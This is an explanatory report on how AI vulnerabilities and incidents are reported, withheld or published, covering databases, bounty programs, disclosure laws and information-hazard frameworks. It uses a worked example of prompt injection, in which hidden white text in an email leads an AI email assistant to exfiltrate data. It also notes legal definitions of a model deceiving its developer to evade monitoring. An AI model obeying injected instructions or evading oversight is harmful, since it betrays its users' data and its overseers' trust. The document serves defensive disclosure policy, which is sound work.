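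In its first release, AVID distinguished a vulnerability, which is high-level evidence of a kind of failure, from a report, which gives one example and may be easier to reproduce. The database now accepts new submissions only as reports, because Majumdar wants to wait until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is. This is a reasonable way to avoid arguing over definitions, but AVID is now adding only the type of entry that can contain more detail, and reproducible examples help attackers as well as developers.

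### When the source removes the detail

A database of public documents can still make a disclosure worse. Suppose a local newspaper covers the June theft and prints the attacker's email in full. The company complains, and two days later the newspaper cuts the email from its website. If an AIID editor saved the article on the first day, the database still holds the version with the email.

This follows from the editors' job of preserving evidence. Atherton and McGregor tell them to keep the complete text of a source, apart from clutter such as advertisements, and not to summarise or improve it silently. The database also has exports, which are copies of its contents at one moment. If the editors later removed the attacker's email, it would disappear from the live site but remain in every earlier export.

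Other databases can spread the same information in a different form. The OECD's software writes its summary when it adds an event, so the summary would not automatically change if the newspaper later cut details from its article. AVID offers a tool that collects information from a web address and arranges it as a report ready for submission. This saves volunteers from filling in a long form, but it also makes it easy to copy a dangerous detail before anyone has considered whether to include it.

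Preserving the original matters because a company might persuade a newspaper to remove an embarrassing article that contains nothing an attacker could use, and an archive that followed every deletion would lose much of its value. The extra danger of keeping a copy depends on how far the detail has already spread. One more copy hardly matters if thousands of people shared the attacker's email on the first day, but the database could make a brief mistake permanently public if the article was online for only an hour and few people read it.

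The AIID's privacy rule shows why a partial solution may not work. If an article names an elderly scam victim whose identity adds nothing, editors should omit the name from the record and use a general description. The name can still appear in the saved article, and Atherton and McGregor separately ask researchers not to identify private people just because a source does. A security rule that applied only to the editor's description would have the same gap, because the exploit would be left out of the summary but still appear in full in the saved article.

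### Secrets with a price

Most of what 0DIN receives is not public, because it pays only for original, unpublished flaws. Its rewards range from $500 for minor flaws to $15,000 for the most severe. Under its terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, a finder can first send a short summary and learn within three business days whether the flaw is likely to qualify. After the finder sends the full details, 0DIN tries to validate them within two weeks. The finder must keep the details confidential during that period and, after signing a contract with 0DIN, until the agreed publication date.

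0DIN contacts the developer only after it has a contract with the finder. It first sends an overview, and the developer can then ask for the full report. For a flaw in an application, the developer gets up to 120 days before publication. If 0DIN can't reach the developer after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

Suppose the researcher sent the email assistant's flaw to 0DIN on 10 March and signed a contract on 24 March. If the company replied on 24 March, 0DIN could delay publication until 22 July, well after the June theft. If the company never replied, 0DIN would stop trying to reach it on 7 April and publish by 7 May. The longer delay gives developers a good reason to reply, but customers of a company that did so might wait eleven weeks longer for a warning. The 120-day limit is also long compared with the 30 days that Project Zero and Anthropic are moving towards.

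0DIN sets no deadline for publishing a flaw in a model. It publishes the flaw after deciding, "in our sole discretion", that it no longer materially affects mainstream models. This suits jailbreaks better than a fixed number of days would, because many can't be completely fixed. However, a jailbreak that keeps working could stay secret indefinitely. And because the condition covers only mainstream models, a published jailbreak may still work on older models that people are running.

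0DIN's payment rules split the reward between two people who report the same flaw within seven days, if the flaw is of at least medium severity. The rule shows that 0DIN planned for rediscovery, but not how often it happens.

0DIN keeps a public index of disclosed flaws but requires a login for its hosted scanner and threat-feed dashboards. One entry in the index concerns the theft of data from Le Chat, an assistant made by the French company Mistral, through instructions in an email. This flaw is very similar to the hypothetical email assistant's.

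0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* says that each validated submission becomes an automated test, a finding for a customer or a signal for evaluating models. Customers may therefore be able to test for a flaw before the public can read about it. The terms don't specify how early customers can get access.

### MITRE's circle of trusted contributors

AI Incident Sharing is a MITRE service for organisations that have suffered an incident and don't want the public to know. MITRE launched it in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive anonymised data about other incidents. MITRE uses a similar approach in an aviation safety database.

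Anonymity is meant to encourage companies to report incidents. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati said anonymity lets organisations share incidents without worrying about damage to their reputations. She also said the form had few compulsory fields, to make reporting easier. When Longpre and colleagues later examined the form, it had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. Of the 12 systems they studied, only CISA's form had more compulsory fields.

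The long form lets members compare an incident with what they see on their own systems. The records in MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) use STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about computer attacks. A record can describe the affected AI system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

Removing names helps protect the victim and can still let members learn how the attack worked. If the bookkeeper's firm submitted the June theft, members could learn about the white text without learning whose mailbox the attacker had emptied. They might also need the assistant's name to know whether they were using it, but in a small market the product and the date could be enough to identify the firm. MITRE has to weigh the submitter's privacy against the members' need for detail. We found no published rule on when the wider public may learn of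 an incident.

A small firm can submit an incident as easily as a bank can, but it probably has nobody to read a technical data feed. It would benefit more from a plain public warning, which the sharing arrangement does not guarantee.

For 2025, MITRE planned to speed up the sharing of anonymised incidents and create vulnerability reports that others could verify and reproduce (MITRE, 2025). The results reported a year later are mostly about ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI and defences against them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that contributors can now propose techniques, defences and case studies more easily. ATLAS comes out monthly and has added more than 45 techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies.

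The project also helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which analyses a new incident quickly so that defenders get advice sooner. Another part lets organisations rehearse attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot, and MITRE plans to release the code publicly. Cunningham and Dotter announce no change to who can see the anonymised incidents and don't report how many members have shared any. MITRE's public work has clearly grown, but there is no comparable evidence about its restricted work.

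### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for their work on FLARE-AI, drawn from AI developers, security coordinators and databases, including the six above. They looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

| Feature | Number of systems | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 3 | Anthropic, CERT/CC, AIID |
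| Has a route to public disclosure | 9 | All except CISA, MITRE and OpenAI's form for harmful content |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 | All except AIID, AVID, AIAAIC and OpenAI's form for harmful content |
| Asks whether the flaw is already public, or soon will be | 2 | CERT/CC and Google |

Three of the four systems without coordination are public databases. A finder who sends one of them an unpublished flaw can't assume that anyone will tell the developer. The database won't necessarily publish the flaw immediately. The AIID, for example, needs a public source first. But a finder who wants coordinated disclosure should approach the developer or a coordinator before submitting to these databases.

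An editor who receives an account of the June theft needs to know whether the flaw is already public and whether somebody is preparing a patch. Two of the forms help by asking about earlier disclosure. Coordinators and other recipients told Longpre and colleagues that information about public disclosure was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Adding the question to the other forms would be an easy improvement, although the bookkeeper might not know the answer.

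The nine with a route to public disclosure may not use it, so their number is a poor guide to how many reports the public sees. Longpre and colleagues include the OECD among the nine, although its reporting framework did not yet have a public submission form and some countries were using it to share information internally. They also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive.

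### One report, many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to spare finders from filling in a dozen forms. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. A report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

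The finder can download the finished report without FLARE-AI keeping a copy on its server. If the finder wants to send it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and the type of flaw, and the finder chooses among dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* names CERT, CISA, the AIID and AVID as possible recipients. The report is machine-readable, so recipients don't have to enter it into their own systems by hand.

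Longpre and colleagues describe a design in which incident databases receive public information while developers receive the full technical details. A report can also record whether, when and through which channels the finder intends to publish. With these features, a finder can warn several developers without giving every database a working exploit.

The system still depends on separating the public description from the exploit, which is easy when the exploit is a page of code. With the email assistant, the description tells readers most of what they need to repeat the attack, so the finder would have to notice this and remove the details of how the attack works before sending the report to a public database.

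Longpre and colleagues warn that gathering flaw reports in one place would attract attackers looking for unfixed weaknesses, and that people could abuse the system for distributing reports if it lacked proper access controls. Their main protection is that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and lets the finder decide where to send them.

This protection removes one obvious target, but each recipient still gets a copy and could leak it. Sending a secret to ten organisations may be worth that risk if all ten can fix something, but it isn't if seven are databases that can only wait. A finder with an unpatched flaw should therefore choose recipients by what they can do about it, even though adding another takes only a click.

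FLARE-AI's effect on safety is still unknown, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. This helped the team correct confusing terms and add missing options.

### What the OECD's 29 fields leave out

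*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 reporting fields for the OECD, seven of them compulsory. The fields include the harm and its severity, the people affected, the industry, the data and the AI model. They are meant to let countries compare incidents and to support both voluntary and legally required reports.

The team selected the 29 fields from a list of 88 drawn from four existing resources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls and the OECD's incident monitor. A field generally qualified if at least three of the four had it, although the team could add others that supplied essential detail. None of the four was mainly a security database, which probably explains why the 29 fields include no questions about attackers.

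The OECD blog post *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, by contributors to *Mind the Gap*, criticises the OECD framework for omitting information that a security team needs to decide how much to publish. In its example, a home security camera fails to recognise a person who has altered their face. The team would need to know how easily other people could do the same, how many of them already know the trick, how common the camera is, and whether other products contain the same parts.

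Without the answers, nobody can compare the benefit of warning the camera's owners with the harm of teaching burglars the trick. Two incidents could have identical entries in all 29 fields but call for opposite decisions about publication if burglars already share one trick and only one researcher knows the other.

The blog post also explains why new fields about attackers should not be compulsory for everyone. A person reporting discrimination or an injury from a robot often has no attacker to describe, and a long list of security questions could obscure the important facts. The post recommends either extra fields that appear only for security incidents or a separate security process with a clear way to transfer reports. FLARE-AI already works much like the first option, since it shows questions about an attacker's resources and aims only when malicious use is plausible.

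The extra fields would create a new problem for a public database, because a precise account of what an attack requires also helps attackers carry it out. The OECD's published method for its monitor doesn't include a restricted section, and the monitor would need one before it could safely collect these details about a flaw that can still be exploited.

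## What must be reported to governments, and what do they make public?

Most public AI databases have no place to store confidential records. Governments are starting to build confidential collections through laws that require companies to report certain incidents and vulnerabilities to officials. Most of these laws cover only very serious events. Only one, a law about software in general, would clearly require a report of the June theft through the email assistant.

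### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
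- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three states define the term in virtually the same way. A model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One example is a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision.

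SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

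New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and their forms require the same four things. Developers have 72 hours to report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that in Illinois this period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also uses a reasonable-belief test, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A developer may therefore have to report before it understands what went wrong. In New York the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

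None of the three laws would cover the June theft. Nobody died, the loss was far below a billion dollars, and the assistant's maker may have rented its model from someone else. The laws would not cover the researcher's discovery in March either, because it was not an incident. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the group Disclose.io, found no protection in any of these laws for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

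### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, is five days.

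The other duty, in Article 73, concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must report to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Because the incident-reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, in practice it won't take effect until those dates either.

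The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, would cover the email assistant. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The amount of damage doesn't matter, so even the failed attack in May would count if the company had reliable evidence of it. The Act would cover an assistant that customers install, but it might not cover one that exists only as a website.

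Suppose the company learned of the May attack at 9 a.m. on Monday 10 May 2027. It would owe an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The company would also have to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it did so promptly, the second firm could switch off automatic sending before June. All of this depends on the company learning of the attack, and the bookkeeper's firm has no duty to tell it.

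The report goes through a shared platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national response team. That team normally passes it on without delay to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Article 16 lets the team delay this in exceptional circumstances, particularly at the manufacturer's request. The team needs a justified cybersecurity reason, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure, and can wait only as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the report.

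In rarer cases, even ENISA at first receives only the fact that a report exists, general information about the product and the exploit, and the fact that someone has raised security concerns. The manufacturer must indicate one of the following:

- attackers have exploited the vulnerability in only one member state, as far as anyone knows
- sharing the report would harm that state's essential interests
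- sharing it would itself create an imminent high risk

If ENISA sees a danger to the wider market, it can recommend that the national team release the full report. This delay affects only the sharing of reports between authorities. The manufacturer must still report by the original deadline and warn users.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
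| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Reports are exempt from the public records law | Anonymised totals in a yearly report to lawmakers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Wider access than in California, according to the State Senate | A yearly report on AI safety |
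| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Some information is exempt from the freedom of information law | A yearly report |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests | No summary required |
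| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, postponed | System providers | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | As above | No summary required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Attackers exploit a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Authorities can delay sharing | A database entry once there is a fix |

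### Records that only officials can read

California's reporting law creates a collection of incident reports that the public can't see or request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's own security and national security. The largest developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which only staff with a specific need to know may read.

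The exemption from the public records law has no end date. Unlike an embargo, it can keep a report confidential long after the developer has fixed the problem and the report is no longer useful to attackers. An easy improvement to the law would be to require the office to review old reports and release those that no longer pose a risk.

SB 53 instead requires an annual public report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that the California Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. Each report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

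It is hard to keep companies anonymous when there are so few frontier developers. If the report mentioned that one company lost control of a model in March, readers would try to guess which one. They would learn almost nothing from a total of two incidents alone. Lawmakers can use totals to see whether reported incidents are becoming more common, but customers can't use them to work out which product to stop using.

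California can let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The federal rule doesn't have to require that reports go to California, so the total in the state's annual report could leave out incidents reported only to the federal government.

Illinois will also publish annual reports, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The law exempts certain information from freedom of information requests, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation. New York's Senate says that its law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's, though this does not necessarily mean the public will have access.

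The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest towards a usable public record. Once a reported vulnerability is publicly known and a fix or mitigation is available, ENISA adds it to the EU's vulnerability database, in agreement with the manufacturer. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, including the affected product, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the patch. Fixing a vulnerability without disclosing it will therefore become much harder to defend legally in Europe. The main weakness is that neither rule requires publication if a vulnerability is never fixed or mitigated.

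### A proposed American database

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would create a national database of AI flaws. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it on 18 June 2026. Reporting would be voluntary. NIST would run the programme in consultation with CISA, and could build a new database or adapt an existing one.

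The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which Ross offered in committee, covers far more than the state laws. It defines a flaw almost exactly as FLARE-AI does, so both the email assistant's vulnerability and a biased junk filter would count as flaws. NIST would bring companies, researchers and civil society groups together to agree on definitions, measures of severity and norms for "when it is appropriate to publicly disclose such flaws". They would also consider whether voluntary tracking of AI incidents is useful enough to justify its cost.

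The bill sets no disclosure window and doesn't specify whether part of the database would be confidential. It leaves these decisions, the hardest ones, to the people NIST brings together. It also creates no new exemption from federal freedom of information law. Existing exemptions for confidential business information might cover some reports, but a company deciding whether to volunteer an unpatched flaw would want more certainty. NIST would have to report to Congress on the programme's progress within three years.

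The House Science Committee passed the bill as part of a package, as it announced in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The bill appears to have stalled since then. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). A broader draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS.

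In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) welcomes H.R. 9333 and advises governments to start with security incidents. Governments have collected security data for decades, and companies are less likely to resist reporting it than reporting harms that could help people sue them. This advice is politically sensible, but security reports can do the most damage if they leak, so a government that starts with them needs strong protections from the first day.

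### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered in June. The Treasury leads it, with the Pentagon and CISA. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle deals mainly with software vulnerabilities that AI discovers, so jailbreaks might not be in scope.

The White House (2026) says the plan is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, set priorities and quickly get information about threats and repairs to defenders. Under the plan, reports arrive through VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Software and AI analyse and rank the reports, and CERT/CC then decides which to take through coordinated disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as the intended recipients of validated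 findings. The public would presumably learn of a vulnerability later, through CERT/CC's usual notices.

A month after the launch, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted the clearinghouse could do all this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, pointed out that coordinating scans works only for people who take part, and researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. A report that waited six weeks would pass a 30-day disclosure deadline before anyone at the clearinghouse had read it.

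Some critics questioned putting the Treasury in charge. Moussouris said researchers and companies had come to trust CERT/CC and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury had no such relationships. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), written before the launch, opposed the idea of a state clearinghouse and preferred decentralised, industry-led disclosure, with Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a model.

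The most relevant concern for a database is that a large collection of unpatched vulnerabilities is itself worth attacking. Moussouris called it a "juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one system instead of more than a thousand projects. Unlike FLARE-AI, a clearinghouse has to keep reports in one place to find duplicates. It could at least delete technical details after passing them to the developer.

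The experts were more positive about helping people once a fix exists. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and how to respond. Moussouris saw real value in checking reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers. Volunteer maintainers with a queue of AI-found reports would probably welcome that, as long as somebody paid for the analysts.

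Companies also had little information to help them decide whether to take part. At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply. Wiley's lawyers cited a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. As of early September, that law was due to expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

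### Could governments exploit what companies report?

A government that learns of a vulnerability can warn the public or use it for spying. Gold Eagle raises this concern because it involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order creating Gold Eagle gives a role to the NSA's director. The director's role doesn't show that anyone has misused a report, but a company can reasonably ask who will read what it submits.

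China has the most far-reaching rules. Since 1 September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule covers every vulnerability, exploited or not, so the ministry often learns of a problem before a patch exists. Researchers generally may not publish before a fix is ready, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

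The Chinese government says the rules are meant to get vulnerabilities fixed quickly and to stop people from publicising them irresponsibly. Some parts, such as a ban on releasing tools made for exploiting a vulnerability, resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure. The government also takes the reporting duty seriously. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

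Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, that the ministry shares reports with China's national response centre. The centre's partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also conducts hacking operations. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of unknown vulnerabilities. This evidence shows how reports could reach state hackers and makes it plausible that the rules contributed to attacks, but it doesn't trace a particular report from a company to an attack, which outsiders would rarely be able to do.

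There is more direct evidence that spies can distort a public database. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, was unusually slow to publish some dangerous vulnerabilities, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. In 2018 the company reported that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of at least 267 of these entries, which hid the delays. Readers can't detect such a change from the current date alone, but they can by comparing the entry with an independent copy saved before the change.

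The United States government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal vulnerabilities it knows about. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, representatives of several departments weigh the danger a vulnerability poses to the public against its value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The NSA provides the secretariat. If the government keeps a vulnerability secret, the representatives reconsider it every year.

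The government says it keeps some vulnerabilities secret because they let it obtain intelligence it could not get otherwise, and that disclosure is the better choice in the vast majority of cases. The public can't check this properly. An unclassified report for 2023 counted 39 disclosed vulnerabilities, including ten that the government had reviewed in earlier years and presumably kept secret in the meantime. The report did not include the number that the government was still keeping secret.

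EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a Windows vulnerability, shows the harm secrecy can cause. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. After someone stole it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Late updates were partly to blame, since the patch was two months old by then, but an earlier warning from the NSA would have given those hospitals years to install it.

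Faster rediscovery also weakens the case for keeping vulnerabilities secret. If the chance of rediscovery is 0.002 per day, someone else has a 52% chance of finding a vulnerability before the first annual review. At 0.02 per day, the chance is over 99.9%. RAND's much lower 2017 estimate made long secrecy look safer, but it may no longer hold. A yearly review is probably too slow for any flaw that a widely available model can find.

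China requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, while the American process mostly covers those the government finds or buys. Gold Eagle and the Cyber Resilience Act bring Western governments closer to receiving a steady supply of vulnerabilities from companies, but Gold Eagle is voluntary and the Act's reporting duty covers only vulnerabilities that attackers already use. AI companies also share some findings outside such schemes, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 with weaknesses in cryptography.

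In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that rapid reporting could give governments a store of unpatched vulnerabilities to use for surveillance. They proposed banning agencies from using or sharing the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes. Such a ban would give companies more reason to trust the system and would be simple to write into a clearinghouse's rules. Enforcing it would require an inspector with access to the secret records, because nobody outside the government could tell whether an agency had discovered a vulnerability itself or read about it in a company's report.

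## When should a database withhold a record, and for how long?

A database that keeps unpatched flaws secret becomes a target, just as a government clearinghouse does, so it needs a good reason for each record it withholds. The OECD blog post on AI safety and security gives the simplest published test: people can discuss a weakness widely if attackers already know about it, but if very few people do, the case for secrecy is stronger until the affected systems have a patch.

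The test gives a clear answer for the email assistant in March, when only the researcher and the company know about the flaw, and it would also give one if criminals were sharing the white-text email. It is less useful in May, when a single attacker has found the trick. Editors usually can't tell which of these situations they are in, because attackers don't reveal what they know. The test also assumes that a patch is coming. If nobody can patch a flaw, following the test literally would mean keeping the flaw secret forever.

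### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many kinds it lists are especially relevant to databases.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The exact text of the white-text email is a much smaller example. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An editor who deletes the white-text email from a record but explains that the assistant follows instructions in incoming mail removes the data hazard but leaves the idea hazard.

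A database can create an attention hazard even when it draws only on public documents. Adversaries have to work out which of many possible attacks are worth trying, and pointing to the most promising ones shortens their search. If thousands of people have already shared an attack, one more entry adds little risk. If it appeared only in an obscure conference paper, an entry that rates it as critical and names the affected products could bring it to many more attackers.

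Trying to hide something can also attract attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Deleting a published record may draw attention to it, which is a good reason for editors to decide whether to withhold a record before publishing it.

Bostrom catalogued information hazards but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of information. Almost every useful vulnerability record is an information hazard by his definition. The label therefore identifies a risk of publishing, which an editor still has to weigh against the benefit.

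### Who gains more from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives factors for making the comparison. It discusses AI research that people could misuse, but most of the factors also apply to a database record.

| Factor | Publication helps defenders more if | Publication helps attackers more if |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers already know | They have the information or would soon find it | They would be unlikely to find it themselves |
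| What attackers can do with it | They would still need rare skills or equipment | The record contains everything they need |
| What defenders already know | The record alerts them to a hidden problem | They already know about the problem |
| People to work on a solution | Many would start after reading the record | Hardly anyone would |
| The solution | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is fundamental to the system |
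| Spreading the solution | One developer can apply it for everybody | Many people must change their equipment or habits |

Attackers gain most from a published record when they are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want to exploit a flaw. Twenty could find it themselves, and 300 could exploit it after reading a description, so publishing the description adds 280 potential attackers. Including a working exploit that 900 of them could use would raise that to 880.

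Since 2020, AI tools have probably made a record less helpful to the most skilled attackers and more helpful to the least skilled.

Advice meant for defenders can also help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others learn to detect such articles. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

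Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same information. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever hold anything back, so they suggest asking which decision the whole field should adopt. This rule is sensible for information that somebody might soon publish, but it still allows an editor to consider whether a detail is already widely public.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early model for generating text, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt and released a version of the model to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the most capable wrongdoers are only some of the people who might misuse a model. Others may be unable to rebuild one, and many who could rebuild one from a paper could not have had the original idea.

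Some flaws cannot be fixed with a patch. In 2003, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete solution was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. In another case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Employees can learn to check such calls, but no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

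Disclosure is usually the better choice for software vulnerabilities because patches are quick to write and install. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a "significant fraction of cases". But many AI flaws are bugs in ordinary software, so their conclusion does not show that most AI flaw records should stay secret. In the email assistant, only the model's failure to distinguish whose instructions to follow resembles the master key.

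The framework covers only security and leaves out benefits of publication such as holding a developer accountable. An editor could therefore find that a record slightly helps attackers and still have good reason to publish it.

### Transluce's rules

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sets rules for disclosing its own findings in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 27 August 2026. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that is widely considered undesirable, could soon give malicious actors meaningful help in causing concrete harm, and can feasibly be addressed with a specific technical fix. This includes conventional security holes and a small minority of failures in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks.

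Transluce usually tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If other companies' systems might have the same weakness, Transluce may tell those companies too.

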